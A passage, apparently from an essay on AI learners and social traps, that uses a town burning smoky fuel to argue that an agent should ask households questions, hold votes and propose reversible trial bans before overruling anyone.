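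The second error is dangerous because almost anything people do together could be a trap, so someone who wants to overrule them can always claim that they would secretly welcome being overruled. Contented people can't disprove this through their behaviour, so they need to be able to disprove it by saying no. Whoever claims that people are trapped should have to name the alternative and show that those people prefer it.

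The drawback of that standard is that some people will say no because they are misinformed or afraid, and the harm will continue. A learner can give them information or suggest a trial, but if they still refuse, it has no good grounds for calling their situation a trap. There may be other grounds for acting. For instance, if a contented majority is making a few neighbours ill, that is a reason to protect the neighbours, and it doesn't depend on claiming that the majority secretly wants to stop.

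A limited measure can also reduce the damage from either error. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) write in *Product market traps in social media* that their results could support several policies, including taxes and broad restrictions, but that the case is clearest for restricting design features that make people afraid of missing out. If such a restriction works, students who like the apps can keep using them, and students who don't can leave with less fear of missing out.

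### What to ask and what to leave alone

A learner that is unsure about the town could ask each household three questions. It should first explain what the smoke does and how the town would enforce a ban. The table lists the answers to expect from a trapped household that considers only itself, a trapped household that would follow its neighbours' example, and a contented household.

| Question | Trapped, self-interested | Trapped, would follow others | Content |
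|---|---|---|---|
| Would you stop burning if your neighbours carried on? | No | No | No |
| Would you stop if nearly all of them stopped? | No | Yes | No |
| Would you want a rule that made everyone stop, including you? | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last question separates both trapped households from the contented one. The second question helps the learner choose a remedy, since a town of willing followers may need only a public pledge. The learner could then ask what each household would pay for the rule, or want in return for accepting it, to find out whether those who gain from the rule could compensate those who lose.

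Asking the households is worthwhile even if only payoffs count. Suppose the learner thinks d is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01. Imposing the ban at once gives each household an average gain of 40.5. Holding an honest vote first, and banning the fuel only if the households want it, gives an average gain of 45 minus the burden of the vote. A vote also makes the decision independent of the learner's prior.

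While it waits for answers, the learner shouldn't impose a ban or treat the smoke as something to protect. It should also be careful about helping households one at a time, because giving each household what it asks for can leave them all worse off. Suppose a dirtier fuel saves each household 12 instead of 10 but does 1.5 of harm to everyone instead of 1. Any single household would ask for it, because the extra saving of 2 exceeds the extra 0.5 of harm from its own chimney. If the learner supplied all 100, each would end at −138 instead of −90.

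The learner could instead propose a trial ban with a fixed end date. The ban would start only if the households voted for it, and they would vote again before it expired. They should keep their old stoves during the trial so that they can go back to using them if they vote to end the ban.
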